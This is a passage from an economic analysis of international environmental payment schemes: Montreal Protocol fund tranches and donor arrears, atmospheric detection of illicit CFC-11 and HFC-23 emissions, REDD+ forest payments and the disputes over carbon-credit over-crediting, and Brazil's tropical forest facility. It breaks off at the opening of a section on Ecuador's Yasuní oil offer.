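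In practice, countries often submitted tranche requests late, and the committee rarely penalized them. At its three meetings between November 2009 and July 2010, 44 of 70, 25 of 55 and 18 of 32 requests arrived on time. The committee sent letters about the rest and imposed the penalty clause once in that period. A late request does not always mean a missed target, since the government may have been slow to spend its last tranche or finish a report. The committee also held up North Korea's projects because of trouble getting money into the country.

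The single penalty could mean that the threat worked or that the committee disliked using it. The model agreement makes leniency easy, because once the committee has ruled on a breach, the same breach can't block later tranches. Recipients hold half the committee's seats, and the treaty's contingency clause lets a government blame a breach on a shortage of money. Such a committee would usually find it easier to wait for better figures than to take money away.

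### What the money achieved

By May 2023 the fund had approved $4 billion for 9,300 projects in 144 developing countries, according to Birmpili. Down To Earth's *China announces major cuts in industrial production of ozone depleting substances* reported that the World Bank's projects in China had eliminated more than 219,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals over some twenty years, nearly three years ahead of the treaty's schedule. The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of these substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The newer work on HFCs is much smaller, at $295.6 million in the ten years to October 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling*.

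These totals do not establish additionality, which means that the reductions would not have happened without the money. Substitutes were becoming cheaper, and the trade ban already gave exporters a reason to abandon CFCs. Some factories would have converted without a grant, and others would have closed. A national ceiling corrects the fund's earlier practice of counting conversions while total use grew, but it does not show why use fell. China may have finished early because the money sped it up or because the original schedule was easy.

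Additionality may matter less here than in a scheme that sells credits. A donor to the ozone fund pays for compliance with a treaty limit, and it gets that even if some of the money was unnecessary. But the designers of another fund would want to know the smallest payment that would have worked, and they can learn little about that from the total.

### The return of CFC-11

The most serious failure came after the payments for CFCs had ended. CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and equipment, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that they had risen.

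Scientists can estimate world emissions without asking any government. They measure the gas at remote sites, calculate how much the atmosphere holds, and add back the amount that sunlight destroys:

emissions = change in the atmospheric stock + stock ÷ lifetime.

The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas lasts about 52 years on average, so about 106,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the stock fell by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 56,000 tonnes, and if it fell by 37,000, they must have been about 69,000.

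Montzka and colleagues found that the decline in CFC-11 concentrations had slowed by about half after 2012. In their simplest model, emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although changes in air circulation might account for as much as half of that. Concentrations were higher in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and the gap had widened by about half, which suggested a source in the north. Countries were reporting almost no production, so the most likely explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 in secret.

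*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind had crossed polluted areas, and the researchers used weather models to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest might have come from China or elsewhere, but too few stations were close enough to tell.

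More CFC-11 was probably produced than the emissions suggested, because foam traps much of the gas used to expand it and releases it over decades. Foam makers had a motive to buy CFC-11 illegally, since it was cheaper than the HCFC that had replaced it, and the phase-out of that HCFC was now making it scarcer.

The parties asked for an investigation, and TEAP (2019) examined the production of CFC-11 and related chemicals. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, inspected foam companies and tightened their controls. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen sharply in 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the rise. Park and colleagues found a matching fall in eastern China. Public exposure and Chinese enforcement are the most likely reasons, although the atmospheric data can't separate their effects.

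China's 1999 agreement was of little help in this case. Its ten years of payments had ended by the time emissions rose, so the fund had no CFC tranche left to withhold. The fund was still paying China to phase out HCFCs and could have threatened to withhold that money, but doing so would have put the HCFC phase-out at risk too. The verifiers had also examined only registered plants and official records, which an illegal producer would avoid.

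### Gaps in the figures for other chemicals

HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, presents a similar problem. After the carbon credits for destroying it ended, world emissions quickly rose above their earlier level, and many producers may have begun releasing the gas, according to Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*. In 2015 China required new HCFC-22 plants to control HFC-23 and offered existing plants incentives to do so. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley and colleagues (2020) calculated that the controls China and India reported should have cut world emissions to about 2,400 tonnes in 2017, but air measurements implied about 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

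Plants may have switched off their destruction equipment, or some production may have gone unreported. Either would make officially recorded emissions lower than atmospheric measurements indicate. A global total is not enough to identify the plants responsible, and the parties have not agreed on an explanation.

In November 2026, they responded cautiously. They encouraged governments to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, but left this voluntary, and asked the Protocol's scientific panel for more analysis. They could not agree on how to strengthen licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade. They also made no decision on new monitoring stations, because they had not settled the operating arrangements for potential host countries. Their talks had covered liability and data-sharing, and a government might hesitate to host a station whose data could be evidence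 against it or a neighbour. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announced that the fund had decided in July to pay for pilot monitoring projects.

Official figures can sometimes point to possible illegal trade without any air samples. The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates that developing countries reported making 19,976 ODP tonnes more HCFCs than they reported using between 2014 and 2024, or about 1.7 years' use at the 2025 limit. Unsold stocks shouldn't explain such a gap, because the treaty counts them as consumption. Much of the difference should therefore be exports that no developing country recorded as imports. Some may have gone legally to developed countries, but those countries have nearly stopped using HCFCs. The agency campaigns against illegal trade, and its figures do not prove that any took place,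 but inspectors can use them to decide where to look.

### When tranches work

The fund could pay by results because a tonne of CFC-11 is the same everywhere and governments had agreed how to count it. If countries had only promised to "manage chemicals responsibly", the committee would have argued over every tranche. Paying for forest results is harder, because the payer has to compare the forest with a forecast of what would have happened to it without the payments.

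It also helped that a few large plants made most of the chemicals. Auditors could visit them, check their raw materials and watch workers dismantle the equipment. Verification was weakest where chemicals could be made cheaply in hidden, unregistered plants, as with the CFC-11 that supplied small foam makers, because a fund could miss these plants even if it closed every registered one.

Atmospheric measurements, which no recipient controlled, then revealed a violation that had not shown up in the paperwork. Detection was slow, since researchers published the CFC-11 finding about six years after emissions began to rise. The method also worked best near existing monitoring stations.

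An agreement on frontier AI could count advanced chips and inspect large data centres, which are also fairly few. But a secret training run releases no gas for foreign scientists to measure. An AI fund would need other evidence that the recipient doesn't control, such as chip makers' sales records or satellite images of power use, and would need to keep collecting it after paying the last tranche.

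## 1991–2026: how donors share the bill and fall into arrears

The Multilateral Fund can withhold a tranche of funding from a country that misses its target, but it has little power over a donor that misses a payment. Donors agree its budget every three years, and a formula sets each donor's share. The Global Environment Facility lets each donor decide how much to give. In 2026, donors agreed a smaller budget for each fund than in the previous round.

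### Dividing the ozone fund's bill

The Multilateral Fund bases its donors' shares on the United Nations scale of assessments, which divides the UN's budget among its members, mainly by national income. The fund scales up the rates of its donors, the parties without Article 5 status, until they add to 100 per cent. No donor pays more than 22 per cent. In practice the cap lowers only the United States' share, and the other donors make up the difference.

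Japan's share for 2024 to 2026 shows the arithmetic. In the UN scale for 2022 to 2024, the United States had a rate of 22 per cent and Japan about 8. The rates of all the donors except the United States added up to roughly 46. Those donors had to cover the 78 per cent that the United States did not, so each one's share was

UN rate × 78 ÷ 46.

This gives Japan a share of about 13.6 per cent. Donors had agreed to contribute $525.6 million in new money, so over the three years Japan owed about $71 million and the United States about $116 million. Without the cap, the United States would have owed $170 million and Japan $62 million.

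With a fixed formula, donors do not have to manoeuvre over who pays, as the four neighbours did in the first section's example. They still have to agree on the total, and the formula gives each of them a reason to keep it low. To save $22 million, the United States has to persuade the others to cut the budget by $100 million, so recipients lose more than four times what the United States saves.

Donors can pay in cash or in promissory notes, written promises to pay that the fund cashes later. They can also meet up to 20 per cent of their contribution with projects they run themselves in developing countries, if the Executive Committee approves the projects.

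Countries with moderate inflation may pay in their own currency at an exchange rate fixed before the three years begin. Their finance ministries then know in advance what they will pay, and the fund takes the exchange-rate risk. Suppose a donor owes $11 million and the fixed rate is $1.10 to the euro. The donor pays €10 million. If the euro falls to $1.00, the fund receives only $10 million and the donor owes nothing more. If the euro rises to $1.20, the fund receives $12 million.

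### Pledges to the Facility

Negotiators can start from the burden-sharing framework of the Global Environment Facility (GEF), but it does not bind them. Donors announce their pledges at the last of four meetings. According to GEF (2026), each then deposits a formal commitment with the World Bank, the Facility's trustee, and pays in four equal instalments, due every November from 2026 to 2029. A donor that pays in promissory notes can spread the cash payments over ten years. One that pays faster than the standard schedule earns a credit, which it can use to increase its recorded contribution or reduce what it pays.

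The round takes full effect once donors responsible for 60 per cent of the contributions have deposited their commitments, but the Facility can start spending a quarter of the money committed once commitments reach 20 per cent. On contributions of $3.9 billion, those thresholds are $2.34 billion and $780 million, so a few prompt donors can start the work while others wait for parliamentary approval.

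The Facility's rules have also allowed donors to hold back part of their contributions when a large donor falls behind. Suppose one donor promises $200 million of a $1 billion round and pays only half. If other donors that promised a combined $400 million also hold back half, the round loses $300 million because of a $100 million default. The threat of this may persuade the first donor to pay, and it reassures the others that they won't have to fund the round alone. If the first donor still doesn't pay, recipients get less money.

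### When a donor does not pay

In the Multilateral Fund's early years, Russia and other former Soviet states were prominent among the donors in arrears. Under the formula, they owed money for other countries' conversions when they could not afford their own.

The United States fell behind on its payments to the Facility in the 1990s for a different reason. It could afford its pledges, but Congress approved less money than the president requested. The same can happen to any donor whose legislature votes on aid every year, because the officials who make a four-year pledge cannot guarantee that the legislature will fund it.

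The Montreal Protocol sets no automatic penalty for such a debt. A donor in arrears to the fund pays no interest and keeps its vote at the parties' meetings. By contrast, a country that owes the UN two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The fund publishes a record of who has paid, and the Executive Committee urges the others to pay. A stronger response would need the parties' agreement.

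Unpaid contributions often reappear in the next budget. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) provides for part of the 2027–2029 budget to come from "anticipated contributions due" for the previous three years. The Facility likewise includes arrears in its carry-over, along with pledges that donors never formalised. Suppose a fund agrees a budget of $100 million, receives $80 million and spends it all. It might then announce a budget of $120 million, made up of $100 million in new contributions and the missing $20 million. If the late donor never pays, recipients will again have less to spend than budgeted.

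The Ozone Secretariat, which organises the parties' meetings and collects their data, also has an arrears problem. It depends on a separate trust fund, to which developing countries also contribute. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) includes a forecast that its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031 if parties pay 75 per cent of their contributions and the Secretariat spends 85 per cent of its budget. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that one delegate called arrears the "root cause" of the Protocol's financial difficulties. To address this, the draft decision would have the Secretariat's head hold discussions with parties two or more years behind.

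### Budgets since 1991

The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those up to 2026 come from TEAP, and the last row is the budget the parties agreed on in Kigali in November 2026.

| Period | New contributions | Carry-over | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240.0 | – | – | 240.0 |
| 1994–1996 | 455.0 | 55.0 | – | 510.0 |
| 1997–1999 | 466.0 | 74.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 440.0 | 35.7 | – | 475.7 |
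| 2003–2005 | 474.0 | 76.0 | 23.0 | 573.0 |
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 470.0 |
| 2009–2011 | 400.0 | 73.9 | 16.1 | 490.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 400.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 | 450.0 |
| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 64.0 | 6.0 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500.0 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 540.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 10.7 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 360.0 | 335.0 | – | 695.0 |

Donors agreed to about $5.2 billion in new contributions from 1991 to 2026. The budgets for those years add up to $6.3 billion, but about $1 billion of that is carry-over, most of which was already included in earlier budgets. By the end of 2025, the Executive Committee had approved $4.38 billion in spending.

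New contributions stayed between $400 million and $526 million in every round from 1994 to 2026. Prices roughly doubled over that time, so donors were committing much less in real terms by the end, even though the parties had added HFCs to the treaty.

The budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record, 79 per cent higher than in the previous round, but new contributions rose by only 11 per cent. Carry-over supplied 44 per cent of the budget, compared with a previous maximum of about 15 per cent. The parties had earlier set aside $246 million due in 2018 to 2020 for use after 2023, and this money probably accounts for more than half of the increase.

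### The Kigali budget

The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed on $695 million after intensive negotiations. That was 28 per cent less than in the previous round. New contributions fell by 32 per cent, to their lowest level since the fund's first three years.

The assessed need was much higher than the agreed budget. allAfrica gives TEAP's later estimate as $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, compared with $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion in May. TEAP revised its estimate after the parties agreed in July on additional analysis for a supplementary report. The revision lowered each end of the range by about 4 per cent, so it explains very little of the cut. The agreed budget covers 57 per cent of the low end of the later estimate and 41 per cent of the high end.

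Few people expected donors to meet the estimate in full. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency recommended only a sum similar to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

Donors mainly argued that the fund still had unspent money. At the July meeting, Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and New Zealand complained of the large rollover this left. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted TEAP to base its estimates on what countries actually used, since the treaty's limits often allow much more. One delegate also pointed to pressure on national budgets. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted the fund to match the needs TEAP had identified.

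The unspent money only partly supports the donors' position. It could mean compliance costs less than TEAP thought, or that countries have been slow to submit plans and will need the money later. There is some evidence for both. TEAP assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the HFC amendment in April would ratify it by 2029, and conceded in July that this was optimistic. But it also left out the cost of digital tools and of the equipment and licences technicians need.

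Spending on HFCs has been slow to start. By November 2026 the fund had approved first plans for at least 91 of the 144 countries it has supported. A country without an approved plan can't draw money for its first cuts, even if it will need that money eventually.

If the delay explains most of the carry-over, the smaller budget only postpones the spending. TEAP's May report spread the cost of cutting HFC use over the nine years to 2035 in two ways. One puts $958 million into 2027 to 2029 and the other $690 million, but both total about $2.3 billion over the nine years. TEAP's later estimate for 2030 to 2032 is $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, not counting any work left over from the present round. If the donors are right about actual use, some of that money will not be needed as countries submit their plans.

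### A smaller round for the Facility

Pledges to the Facility also fell steeply, from $5.3 billion for 2022 to 2026 to an initial $3.9 billion for July 2026 to June 2030. GEF's *Countries pledge $3.9 billion to Global Environment Facility towards ambitious ninth replenishment* (2026) reported the initial figure and said more pledges were expected before the Facility's council met at the end of May. In June, the council endorsed a programme of the same size (GEF, 2026).

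By late October pledges had reached nearly $4.4 billion, according to allAfrica's *CBD COP17*, which attributes the rise to Britain, Spain and Uzbekistan. Britain's pledge of £330 million, worth more than $400 million, probably made up most of the rise, since Spain offered €50 million and Uzbekistan $4.5 million.

American policy probably caused much of the fall. The Trump administration requested no money for the Facility in its 2026 budget, and it had already rescinded $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, a separate body that finances climate projects. The United States had pledged about $600 million to the Facility's previous round. If it pledged nothing this time, that would account for less than half of the initial $1.4 billion fall, but about two-thirds of the $900 million gap that remained in October.

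With a formula like the Multilateral Fund's, the other donors would at least have known their share of an agreed total. Instead, each of the Facility's donors had to decide whether to make up for a missing contribution, and had reason to hope that another donor would.

### China as a recipient

Since China negotiated its entry into the Multilateral Fund in 1990, it has become the second-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, with a rate of about 20 per cent for 2025 to 2027. But it is still an Article 5 party, so it can receive grants from the Fund and owes it no contributions. If the parties reclassified China as a donor, the formula would put it at the 22 per cent cap, alongside the United States, and it would owe about $79 million of the $360 million in new money.

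When the US Senate approved the HFC amendment in 2022, it voted 96 to none to add a declaration that China is not a developing country. The declaration also told the secretary of state to propose removing that status under the Protocol. American officials therefore have a domestic reason to press the point, regardless of the sums involved.

Other donors have been more indirect. In July 2026 the European Union reminded the meeting that the treaty encourages contributions from countries that do not have to pay. Delegates also raised the possibility of calculating costs differently for China, the largest user. TEAP replied that it had only limited public information and would need new instructions to do so. China opposed applying a selective method to individual countries. The choice of method matters because China's past projects cost much less than the guideline rate.

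China can argue that its total income is large because it has a large population, and that its income per person remains far below that of most donors. It also accepted its phase-out schedule as an Article 5 party, a status for which the treaty promised finance. Removing that status partway through the schedule would change the terms after China had agreed to the cuts.

A compromise could leave China's Article 5 status unchanged. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are Article 5 parties but do not draw on the fund for their conversions. China could do the same, keep its later deadlines and also contribute voluntarily.

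Donors would save money but lose some influence over the largest producer. The treaty would still require China to report its data and meet its targets, but the fund would no longer have a tranche to withhold.

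## From 2005: paying countries to keep forests standing

The Multilateral Fund pays for work an inspector can see, such as new charging machines in a refrigerator factory, whereas forest payments reward a country for clearing less land than it otherwise would have. Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed such payments at the UN climate talks in 2005. The resulting scheme, REDD+, takes its name from "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". Degradation is damage, such as logging, that thins a forest without removing it.

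Some REDD+ deals are between governments. Others are local projects that sell carbon credits, as the HFC-23 plants did. The buyers are companies that want to offset their own emissions. Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* counts more than 350 projects worldwide.

### The reference level

A country or project is paid for the difference between its actual forest loss and a reference level, which is the loss that the parties assume would have happened without the scheme. Even if the reference level is right, the benefit can be lost through leakage, when protecting one forest pushes the clearing into another. It can also be lost through a lack of permanence, when a fire or a change of government leads to the release of the carbon later.

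Suppose a country would clear 10,000 hectares a year if nobody paid it. Clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the donor pays $5 a tonne, so each hectare saved earns the country $2,000. The country then cuts its clearing to 8,000 hectares.

| | Accurate reference level | Inflated reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Reference level (hectares) | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Actual clearing (hectares) | 8,000 | 8,000 |
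| Hectares credited | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| Payment | $4 million | $44 million |

With the inflated level, the country could have changed nothing and still collected $40 million. It still has an incentive to improve, because each additional hectare it saves earns another $2,000. An inflated level therefore mainly wastes a donor government's money. It does more harm when a company buys the credits as offsets, because the company emits carbon dioxide in exchange for a reduction that never happened.

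A common method is to set the level at the average of past deforestation. Countries such as Guyana, which have a lot of forest and have cleared very little, would earn almost nothing under this method, so they have an argument for using a forecast instead. Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018) warned in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* that such countries could forecast enormous losses and collect large payments for doing nothing.

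### Norway's three deals

Norway has been the main government buyer. Under a deal announced in 2009, it offered Guyana $250 million over five years. According to Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019), Norway would pay in full if Guyana kept its annual forest loss near or below 0.056 per cent, less as the rate approached 0.1 per cent, and nothing above that. Norway also paid for a monitoring system, which traced more than four-fifths of the deforestation to small-scale gold mining. Part of the money was meant for a hydroelectric project that never went ahead, and Norway still had payments to complete in 2019.

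In 2008 Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion, and it became by far the largest donor to Brazil's Amazon Fund. *Evaluating REDD+ at subnational level* (Correa, Cisneros and colleagues, 2020) describes the fund as the world's largest REDD+ programme, with more than $1 billion in funding. Brazil's own policies had been reducing deforestation since 2004, so some of this money rewarded a decline that was already under way.

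In 2019 Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, and Norway and Germany stopped paying. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund when he returned to the presidency in 2023. He has since claimed a 71 per cent fall in Amazon deforestation between 2022 and 2026, according to Exame's *Filantropia promete US$ 88 milhões ao fundo brasileiro de florestas na COP31* (2026). The change of government probably did more to protect the forest than the return of foreign money, though their effects are hard to separate.

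In 2010, Norway also promised Indonesia up to $1 billion, and the following year Indonesia stopped issuing new permits to clear primary forest and peatland. Indonesia ended the deal in September 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid the first $56 million due for results. The two governments signed a new agreement in 2022, and Norway then paid the $56 million.

*Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) estimated that the reductions from the halt on permits met only 3 to 4 per cent of Indonesia's climate pledge. At the agreed $5 a tonne, they were still worth far more than Norway proposed to pay. So small a payment was probably not Indonesia's main reason for keeping the policy.

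### What happened in Uganda and Guyana

The cleanest evidence that payments can work comes from a randomised trial in Uganda, reported in *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017). In 60 of 121 villages, chosen at random, forest owners were offered a yearly payment per hectare for two years if they left their trees standing. Tree cover fell by 4.2 per cent in the villages with payments and by 9.1 per cent in the others, a difference of about 5.5 hectares per village. The researchers found no sign that owners had moved their clearing to nearby land. Because the villages were chosen at random, the researchers could measure the effect by comparing the two groups, without having to forecast what would have happened without the money.

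*Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) compared Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana", since payments can't be randomly assigned to countries. The synthetic Guyana combined other countries with much forest and little clearing, including Suriname and Gabon, weighted to resemble Guyana before the deal. From 2010 to 2015 Guyana lost 35 per cent less tree cover than the synthetic one, even though a high gold price was encouraging mining. The difference kept 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. If Norway paid the full $250 million, it paid about $20 a tonne, four times the price in the Indonesian deal.

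Tim Laing, an economist who has studied the programme, praised the method but noted that little of the money was spent in Guyana during those years. He found it unclear how the payments could have reduced clearing. But the government might have supervised miners more closely in the hope of receiving the next payment.

The researchers also found that tree loss more than doubled after the payment period and overtook synthetic Guyana's in 2016. Guyana's forestry commission disputed this, and its sharper satellite images showed no surge. A severe El Niño had also killed trees across South America around that time. Both datasets show losses back at a low level in 2018. One or two bad years that coincided with El Niño are weak evidence that the end of the payments caused the losses.

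### The dispute over carbon credits

Local projects have a stronger motive to inflate the reference level, because developers sell every credit it generates. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. They matched each site's earlier forest loss with a combination of unprotected areas, then tracked later losses in both.

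West and colleagues found evidence of reduced deforestation at only six of the 26 sites they could evaluate. Among the 18 projects with enough published data, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison supported only 5.5 million, about 6 per cent. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits as offsets, nearly three times the number supported. West and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap, including reliance on alarming past trends that no longer applied, forecasts that projects kept for ten years at a time, and deliberate inflation.

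The industry objected. Verra, which certifies the projects, complained in its *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023) that the published version covered only 24 of 93 registered projects. Everland, which markets such projects, alleged in Ecosystem Marketplace's *Science vs West* that the researchers had used the wrong baseline figures.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made the most detailed case. Several of them worked for a satellite-mapping company, and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their objections can be checked. One concerns the satellite data. If a map detects a share D of real clearing and wrongly marks a share F of intact forest as cleared, then

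measured saving = true saving × (D − F).

In the dry woodlands of southern Africa, D was 0.19 and F was 0.08 in one test, so the map would show only 11 per cent of the forest a project had saved. In wet forest it would show about 83 per cent. The reply also found poor matches, including a Congolese project in dense rainforest for which three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna. According to the reply, correcting two calculation errors would raise the share of sound credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent. That correction alone leaves the main finding intact, so the reply depends on its objections to the maps and the matching.

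Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 had reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically clear in only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, close to the elevenfold exaggeration in the example above.

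A European satellite dataset showed more clearing inside the projects than the developers' own maps did, so maps that miss clearing do not seem to explain the gap. But that dataset covers moist forest, so the test does not resolve the complaint about African woodlands. The developers' reference areas were a more likely cause, because they were easier to reach than the projects and so more exposed to clearing.

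Another industry objection was that outsiders miss local threats, such as a planned road or a land dispute. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the exaggerated claims. Even a factor three times as strong as ease of access, the strongest influence they could measure, would leave six of 23 projects with exaggerated claims. They put the overall exaggeration at 3.9 times, with two projects responsible for about half of the area claimed. Five projects had claimed too little.

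Some of the same researchers worked on both 2026 papers, and West co-authored one of them. But a largely separate team, Tang and colleagues (2025), reached a similar result for 52 projects. iDiv, a German biodiversity centre involved in the work, reports that about a third of the sites had significantly reduced deforestation and that only 13 per cent of the tradable credits were sound. The evidence therefore suggests that many projects slowed clearing, but by far less than they were paid for.

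### Why a buyer waits

Even with perfect measurements, a buyer might put off paying. Harstad (2012), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, compares a forest to a hostage. Someone who wants timber has to buy it to use it, whereas someone who wants a forest left standing already has that and can wait to pay. But if the owner concludes that nobody will ever pay, she may as well clear the forest.

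Suppose clearing a forest would earn the owner $10 million, losing it would cost the buyer $30 million, and the price of protecting it for good is $20 million. If they had only one chance to deal, the buyer would pay. If they can deal every year, no predictable plan holds up. An owner who expects payment next year will keep the forest, so the buyer has no need to pay this year. In Harstad's solution, each side therefore acts unpredictably. Let M be the value of clearing, V the buyer's loss, P the price, and δ the value today of a dollar next year. When P is above M/δ and below V, the yearly chance that the buyer pays is

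b = M(1 − δ) ÷ [δ(P − M)],

and the chance that the owner clears the forest, if the buyer has not paid, is

c = (1 − δ)P ÷ (V − δP).

When δ is 0.9, the buyer pays with a probability of 11 per cent and the owner clears the forest with a probability of 17 per cent. The forest has a 57 per cent chance of ending up cleared, although it is worth three times as much standing.

If clearing earned $15 million instead and the price stayed the same, the buyer would pay with a probability of 33 per cent, and the chance of losing the forest would fall to 25 per cent. Because the buyer tends to pay sooner when clearing is more profitable, the owner has a reason to make it more profitable, for instance by building roads, and no reason to make the forest more valuable to the buyer. The problem is worse with several buyers, since each hopes that another will pay.

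The result assumes that both sides consider only whether the forest still exists, and so leaves out reputation and binding promises. Norway did not wait for Guyana to start clearing, so the model explains the scarcity of other buyers better than it explains Norway. Harstad notes that the delay would disappear if the buyer always had to deal with the owner, and a fund that must pay every year by a fixed rule would have much the same effect.

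### A fund that pays by the hectare

Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025. Under the full plan, governments and philanthropists would provide $25 billion in loans and guarantees, and private investors would add $100 billion. The facility would invest the money, pay its lenders, and give the surplus to countries with tropical forest.

SWP's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* describes the facility's terms. A country qualifies if it loses less than 0.5 per cent of its forest a year. It receives up to $4 for each hectare of forest still standing, minus a penalty of at least $400 for each hectare cleared. At least a fifth of the money must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

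A country with 10 million hectares that clears 20,000 in a year would earn about $40 million and lose $8 million in penalties. If it halved its clearing, its payment would rise from $32 million to $36 million. The country would receive most of the money whether or not it changed anything, and the penalty provides most of the incentive. But the country has no forecast to inflate, because the facility counts only the forest visible in satellite images.

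Paying for so much safe forest is expensive. At the launch, Lula spoke of 1.1 billion hectares in 73 countries, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP30 launches global forest finance facility amid indigenous rights concerns* (2025). At $4 per hectare, that would cost $4.4 billion a year, nearly fourteen times the Multilateral Fund's annual budget for 2024 to 2026. To produce that from $125 billion, the facility would have to earn 3.5 percentage points more than it pays its lenders, before expenses. UA.News' *Netherlands pledges $500 million for tropical forest conservation* reports that Harstad doubts the facility can satisfy both investors and forest countries.

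It has also raised much less than planned. Pledges reached $6.7 billion at the 2025 climate conference, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025). Brazil's target for the end of 2026 is $10 billion. Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World's Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026) put the total at $7.8 billion on 11 November 2026, after new pledges from Britain and the Netherlands, with the first payments to forest countries planned for 2027. On the same day Exame reported that the investment fund still had to be legally established in Luxembourg and open a bank account. If $10 billion attracted private money in the planned proportion, the facility would have $50 billion, enough to pay about $1.60 a hectare on the same assumptions.

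Norway's pledge, the largest, is also uncertain. Carvalho and Sousa report in *Norway pledges $3B for forest fund, with conditions* that the $3 billion is a loan, which the facility must repay by 2075. Norway required others to provide at least $9.8 billion by 2026 and limited its own share to 20 per cent of the total, so the total would have to reach $15 billion before Norway could lend the full $3 billion. A year later, according to UA.News' *Indonesia and Brazil pledge $1bn each to TFFF*, Norway said it was ready to finance up to 20 per cent of the $10 billion target. That would be only $2 billion, but the $7.8 billion adds up only if it includes all $3 billion.

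### Paying for something not to happen

A country that has spared a forest can still clear it in any later year, so a donor has to keep paying, whereas a factory that has scrapped its CFC equipment and learned to use a substitute has little reason to go back. At 5 per cent interest, paying $4 a year forever costs the donor $80 in today's money. Paying for only ten years costs about $31, but the country can then clear the forest as easily as before. Similarly, a government paid not to train frontier AI could start once the payments ended if it had kept its chips and engineers.

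The recipient must also be able to control whoever would do the damage. The Multilateral Fund gave grants to the factories that had to convert, but Norway paid Guyana's government, when gold miners caused most of the clearing and would lose income if they stopped. A payment large enough to satisfy the government could fail unless officials policed the mines or shared the money with the miners.

Paying one country to keep its forests can move clearing to another. The ozone treaty eventually limited CFCs nearly everywhere, which made it harder for production to move. But Norway's deal with Guyana placed no limit on clearing in neighbouring Suriname, and Roopsind and colleagues could not determine how much had moved there. They suggested a scheme covering several countries in the region, which would require a donor to negotiate reference levels with each.

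## 2007–2026: Ecuador's Yasuní oil offer

In 2007 Ecuador asked the world to pay it for leaving oil underground, much as Norway paid governments for leaving trees standing. The oil lies beneath Yasuní National Park in the Amazon, in three neighbouring fields called Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT). The park is one of the most biodiverse places on Earth and home to the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two Indigenous peoples who avoid contact with outsiders.

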